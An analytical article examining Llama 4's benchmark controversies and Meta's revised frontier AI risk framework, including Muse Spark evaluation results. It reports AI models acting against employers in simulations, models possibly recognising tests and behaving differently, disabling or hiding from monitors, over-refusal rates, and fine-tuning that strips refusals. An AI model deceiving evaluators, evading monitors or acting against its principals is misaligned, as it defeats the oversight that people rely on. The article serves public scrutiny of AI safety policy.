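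The claim began with an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, which spread to Reddit. According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, the writer claimed to work on AI at Meta and said that managers had suggested mixing test sets into the later stages of training to produce a "presentable" result. The writer also claimed to have resigned over it and to have heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had left for the same reason. Nobody verified the post, and many Reddit users doubted it. The claim about the vice-president is hard to reconcile with what is known of Joelle Pineau, the research head who had announced her departure the week before. She worked in a separate research division, thanked her managers warmly and promoted Llama 4 that weekend.

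Al-Dahle answered that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that." His denial covers deliberate training on test sets but not accidental exposure, which heise online described as a common problem, because developers train on vast amounts of public text that often includes benchmark questions.

The rumour spread partly because people were getting uneven results. Maverick scored 16% in one user's test of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. Al-Dahle blamed the services running the models. He said Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and the services would need several days to get their software working properly.

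Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison wrote that one service gave him an answer that repeated the words "The reason" until it ran out of tokens. On another service, Scout followed the same instructions but gave a very short answer. Scoring methods also affected the results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had been rejecting answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Scout's score on the firm's combined index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, The Decoder reported. Maverick was already ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the correction.

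Poor performance on long texts was a more persistent problem. In Fiction.live's comprehension test, Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6% on stories of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on its design to extend that to 10 million, so these stories were well within the range Scout had trained on. Faulty hosting, which Lambert suspected was behind the strangest results, may have contributed to the low scores, but the models could also just be weak at handling long texts.

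None of these tests shows whether Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets. A model that had memorised answers would do well on familiar questions and badly on new ones, but so would a model that was better at short exam questions than at long stories. Artificial Analysis's independent scores do not rule out such training, because they come partly from the same public benchmarks. The accusation rests on one anonymous post, and no later evidence has confirmed it.

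### Private testing before the launch

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions on LM Arena than the one it advertised. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under anonymous names. They traced 27 of these models to Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. The site's separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a Meta competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

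Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so some will be too high by luck, and the developer picks one of those. Suppose 27 identical models each have a true rating of 1300, and their measured ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of the 27 measured ratings will be about 1320 on average.

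The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it but give inconsistent estimates of the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the spread determined the result. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%.

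The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LM Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, and the margins for the larger pair also overlap slightly. The reply supports LM Arena's view that the gain from luck is small, but it does not remove the objection, because a developer who chooses the highest score is exploiting that noise.

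A developer can also gain by finding a version that voters really prefer. LM Arena defended this as useful because a benchmark should help people find the best model. That argument works only if the developer then releases that version, and Meta released a different one. LM Arena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its ranking the experimental Maverick second. Willison was disappointed that LM Arena's first replies did not address companies testing dozens of models and quietly withdrawing the weaker scores.

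Developers get data as well as scores from private tests, because they can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. Cohere collected more than three times as many prompts by running three versions instead of one. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of LM Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LM Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

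Singh and colleagues described an unstated testing policy that favoured a few large companies. LM Arena disputed this, saying that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It agreed to say so more explicitly. It also agreed that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes after release. It did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score and let nobody withdraw one.

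The researchers established that Meta had plenty of opportunity to choose a favourite, but they could not see how its private versions scored. They therefore did not establish that experimental Maverick was the best of the 27 or how many points the choice added. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, also called *The Leaderboard Illusion*, keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta.

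### LeCun's remarks and the fate of Behemoth

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This goes somewhat further than Meta's disclosure, because LeCun spoke of benchmarks in the plural, while the known case concerns only LM Arena. He did not mention the rumour about test sets in the quoted remarks, so they do not support it.

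LeCun was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he did not witness it closely. He had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also leaving, after disagreements with the new leadership, to start a company built on a rival approach. By his account, Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Zuckerberg had sounded much more relaxed on the podcast, where he treated the episode as a lesson about leaderboards.

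Meta never released Behemoth as a Llama 4 model. At the launch, it said that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that the early version still trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zuckerberg had promised news of a fourth model, Llama 4 Reasoning, "in the next month", according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*. Meta's *Llama 4* page offers only Scout and Maverick for download, and its menu lists the newer Muse models first. The page doesn't explain Behemoth's absence, but Lockwood, an outside commentator, writes in a set of technical notes titled *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

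## Meta's rewritten risk policy and the Muse models, 2025 to 2026

After Llama 4, Meta rebuilt its AI division. In June 2025, the month Wiggers left TechCrunch, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. The new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model on 8 April 2026, and Meta presented it in *Introducing Muse Spark*.

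Meta did not publish Muse Spark's weights. People could use the model in Meta's products, and selected partners could reach it through an API, which let their software send requests to the model on Meta's servers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to make later versions open.

Meta published a new risk policy with the model. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is version 2 of its Frontier AI Framework. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous" but did not mention that it had dropped the words "stop development". A change log at the end of the policy records the removal.

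### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: label | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Critical: test | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
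| Critical: next step | Pause, and develop no further without adequate mitigations unless other barriers to the outcome remain | Continue only with validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| High: label | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| High: test | Significant uplift towards a scenario, without enabling it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
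| High: next step | Reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Access to the model | A few experts if critical, a core research team if high | "Heightened access controls" for both |
| Risks | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

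The labels in version 2 are milder, and some of its requirements are less strict. Under version 1.1, staff had to pause work on a model that seemed critical while they investigated. Under the table in version 2, they may proceed with development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. Meta also removed the limits on how many people may use a high-risk or critical model.

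The text below that table is stricter. In it, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is still a halt, although Meta no longer calls it one. The old promise was also conditional, because it applied only while Meta could not mitigate the risk.

For high-risk models, the rewritten policy mostly changes the wording. Version 1.1 banned their release, but it implied an exception, because staff were already supposed to reduce the risk to moderate and Meta could release a moderate-risk model. The new policy explicitly permits release on a stated condition.

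The broader test matters more. By Meta's definitions, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". A model that could carry out a threat scenario, but no better than a rival's model, fell between the tiers of version 1.1 and now belongs in the high tier. The change log slightly overstates the change, since "uniquely enable" was never the test for high risk and remains in half of the test for critical risk.

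Version 2 also drops the procedure that let Meta move a model out of the critical tier if it found another obstacle to the catastrophe. In the earlier example, the imaginary model Heron was moved out of that tier because a gang would still need thousands of bank accounts. Version 2 lists the automated creation of tens of thousands of social media and financial accounts among the capabilities to test for.

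On paper, version 2 covers more models and requires about as much before Meta can continue with them. But it is harder for outsiders to check whether a risk is "acceptable" than whether Meta has stopped developing a model, and Meta still validates its own safeguards.

### New baselines and numbers

Version 2 partly fixes the moving baseline of version 1.1. To be on Meta's list, an outcome must now be impossible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The cyber scenarios likewise compare a model with what attackers could do without frontier AI. In the earlier example of novices attempting a dangerous task, the relevant gain by this standard is 21 points instead of 6. Yet Meta kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models, and does not explain how to reconcile the two baselines.

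The first cyber outcome is also broader. It now covers a model that makes a very damaging attack substantially easier or cheaper against a target with security typical of its kind. Previously, the model had to automate an entire break-in at a well-defended company. Version 1.1 left out attacks on a hospital with old software, but such an attack could now count if it caused large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

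Unlike version 1.1, version 2 has several numerical thresholds. In cybersecurity, testers begin with simple hacking challenges and allow the model ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate risk or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, it is provisionally high-risk, and Meta may not deploy it as planned until testers have tried it on more realistic attacks. A model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt would have a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten, so this test should flag a model long before it can hack reliably.

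Other limits are less demanding. In Meta's example of its standard for biology, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of dangerous requests, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals.

### Loss of control and the people responsible

Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, when they cannot feasibly regain it. The addition of this risk partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's criticism that version 1.1 left out the dangers of AI agents.

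Meta does not try to list every catastrophe that could follow. It tests for the failure of two controls that it thinks many of the routes to catastrophe would have to pass through:

- Assessment before deployment could fail if AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- Monitoring during use could fail if a model disables the monitors or hides its behaviour from them.

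Testers start with fairly simple tasks, such as consistently completing software work that would take a professional at least two hours, or pursuing a second, conflicting task without doing noticeably worse at the first. If a model passes any of these checks, testers give it harder tasks, such as the work of a senior research engineer at Meta.

Meta also looks at how a model tends to behave. One of its example limits is a score of at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model acts against its employer in simulated companies. Meta later reported that the first Muse Spark, released the day after the policy's date, scored 47.7%. The limit is lenient, though the score and the timing do not prove that Meta chose it to fit the model.

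The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign a model's risk tier, and either can approve its deployment. Naming these posts makes it clearer who is responsible than "a leadership team" did. The arrangement also concentrates authority, because the Chief AI Officer, Wang, oversees the whole safety process, supervises the director, and has led the rebuilding of Meta's AI work. Employees may report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises them protection from retaliation, but their reports go to the same two officers and an internal governance team.

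### Muse Spark 1.1 under both versions

In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, dated 9 July 2026, Meta announced a model built for agentic tasks, with better use of tools and computers. This time, outside developers could build on the model through the API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated the same day, shows how the company applied version 2.

| Risk | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Probable tier under version 1.1, before safeguards |
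|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower | High |
| Cyber | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Not covered |

Meta judged that, without safeguards, the model could substantially help people with low or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, and skilled groups obtain high-impact ones. The model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on most of the tests.

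The cyber finding is less certain. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, on the first attempt. On two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, it scored 0.8% and 0.5%, compared with 14.8% and 26.0% for GPT-5.5. Meta also states its conclusion inconsistently. It writes in one place that the model "demonstrated" capabilities at the high-risk level and in another that Meta "cannot rule out" high risk, which fits the low scores better.

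Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1 to refuse dangerous requests, added safeguards on its own servers, took steps to deter persistent misuse and looked for suspicious patterns in users' activity over time. It withheld the full list of protections to avoid helping attackers. The model refused 97.7% of the BioTIER requests, above the required 80%. In a test of cyber misuse, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5. But it also wrongly refused more harmless requests in that test, 5.7% compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.5.

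The loss of control rating depends on behaviour as well as ability. The Agentic Misalignment score fell from 47.7% for the first Muse Spark to 1.1%. Over the same period, the score on a test of situational awareness, or how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. The model may behave better, or it may have become better at recognising tests, which is one of the dangers Meta describes in version 2. The two scores alone are not enough to tell.

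Version 1.1 would probably have led to the same release. The biology results look like significant uplift, which would have put the model in the high tier. Staff would have had to restrict it to a core research team until they reduced the risk to moderate, and could then have released it. It could hardly have been rated critical, because similar models were already on sale and it did not uniquely enable anything. The newer policy was more cautious for this model, since the cyber risk might have needed no special safeguards under version 1.1. That version covered narrower outcomes, and a suspected risk that Meta could not rule out was not enough for the high tier.

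Under version 2, a model is critical if it could contribute to a chemical or biological scenario even before full deployment, including through theft of its weights. But a model that would help a weapon-maker after release would presumably also help one who stole it. If the policy is applied literally, Meta's confidence in its own security must be what keeps such a model in the high tier. In the evaluation report, Meta says only that its security strategy rests on the same principles as for the first Muse Spark.

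### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, together with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2026). According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, the models were released under Apache 2.0, so their users face none of the restrictions in the Llama licences. Zuckerberg's essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, called for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. This argument for spreading AI widely does not show that any particular model is safe to publish.

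Meta did not apply the argument to its strongest models. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder through its API. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping it proprietary.

Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta made it by giving extra safety training to Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the July model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers. Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) estimates that the extra training lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by only about one point, and places it behind the best Chinese open models, such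 as Kimi K3.

The licence resembles Llama's in several ways. As Lambert summarises it, companies must display "Built with Muse" on products that use the model and follow an acceptable use policy. A company with total revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to deploy the model in products, but not for internal research and applications. Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large companies, but a company with 40 million users and $25 million in monthly revenue would exceed the Muse limit.

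The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. Lambert thinks this makes it legally unclear whether developers can safely use the model to generate training data. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

Extra safety training was necessary because most of the protections around Muse Spark 1.1 were on Meta's servers, and people who download weights do not get them. Meta acknowledges this in the model card, the technical description published with the weights, and recommends that developers add their own guardrails. A careful company may add them, but someone who intends harm has no reason to.

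Refusal training is part of the released weights, and it can work well by itself. Meta's refusal scores for Muse Spark 1.1 are for the model without Meta's server-side protections. But fine-tuning can remove the refusals, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning on the day of release.

For an open release, version 2 of the policy requires Meta to consider adversaries who can retrain the model, and testers must train it in the dangerous subject themselves to estimate how capable it could become. If Muse Spark 1.2 was at least as capable in biology as Muse Spark 1.1, Meta could release it openly only after finding either that the new refusals survive retraining or that the model would not contribute substantially even without them. The first finding would be a remarkable technical result, and the second would be hard to reconcile with the high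 rating in July.

Meta might reply that stronger Chinese models were already available to download. This would have been a good argument under version 1.1, because Muse Spark Open could not uniquely enable something that other models also could. The argument is weaker under version 2, because a model can be a material factor in a catastrophe even if the attacker could have used a different one.

Meta released the open model's weights without publishing a full evaluation report, though it could not withdraw the model if outsiders found a mistake in its analysis. It put results in the model card and promised the report "soon", without giving a date. In July, the report on the hosted model had the same date as the launch. Meta had also produced a report on the first Muse Spark. Another, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers a version that coordinates several agents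 to reason for longer.

Version 2 calls for a preparedness report "in a timely manner" with each frontier release, covering risks, test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. It also requires a prompt update after certain changes, such as a move from closed to open release. Neither requirement sets a deadline, so a short delay would not clearly break the promise. It is also unclear whether version 2 still applied. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds of its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a third name for its policy, but did not state them in the announcement.

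California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legal duties. It requires large developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risk, follow it and give reasons for any material change. Meta lists the new labels and tests in its change log for version 2 but gives no reasons for them there. Developers must also send California summaries of the risks from using models internally. These summaries resemble the internal-use reports that Meta promises in version 2.

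The law has a firmer deadline for reports on models. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The report can be part of a model card, so the card for Muse Spark Open may have been enough if it contained the required information. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about the same threshold Meta uses in version 2, so whether it covers Muse Spark Open depends on how much computing power Meta used to train it.
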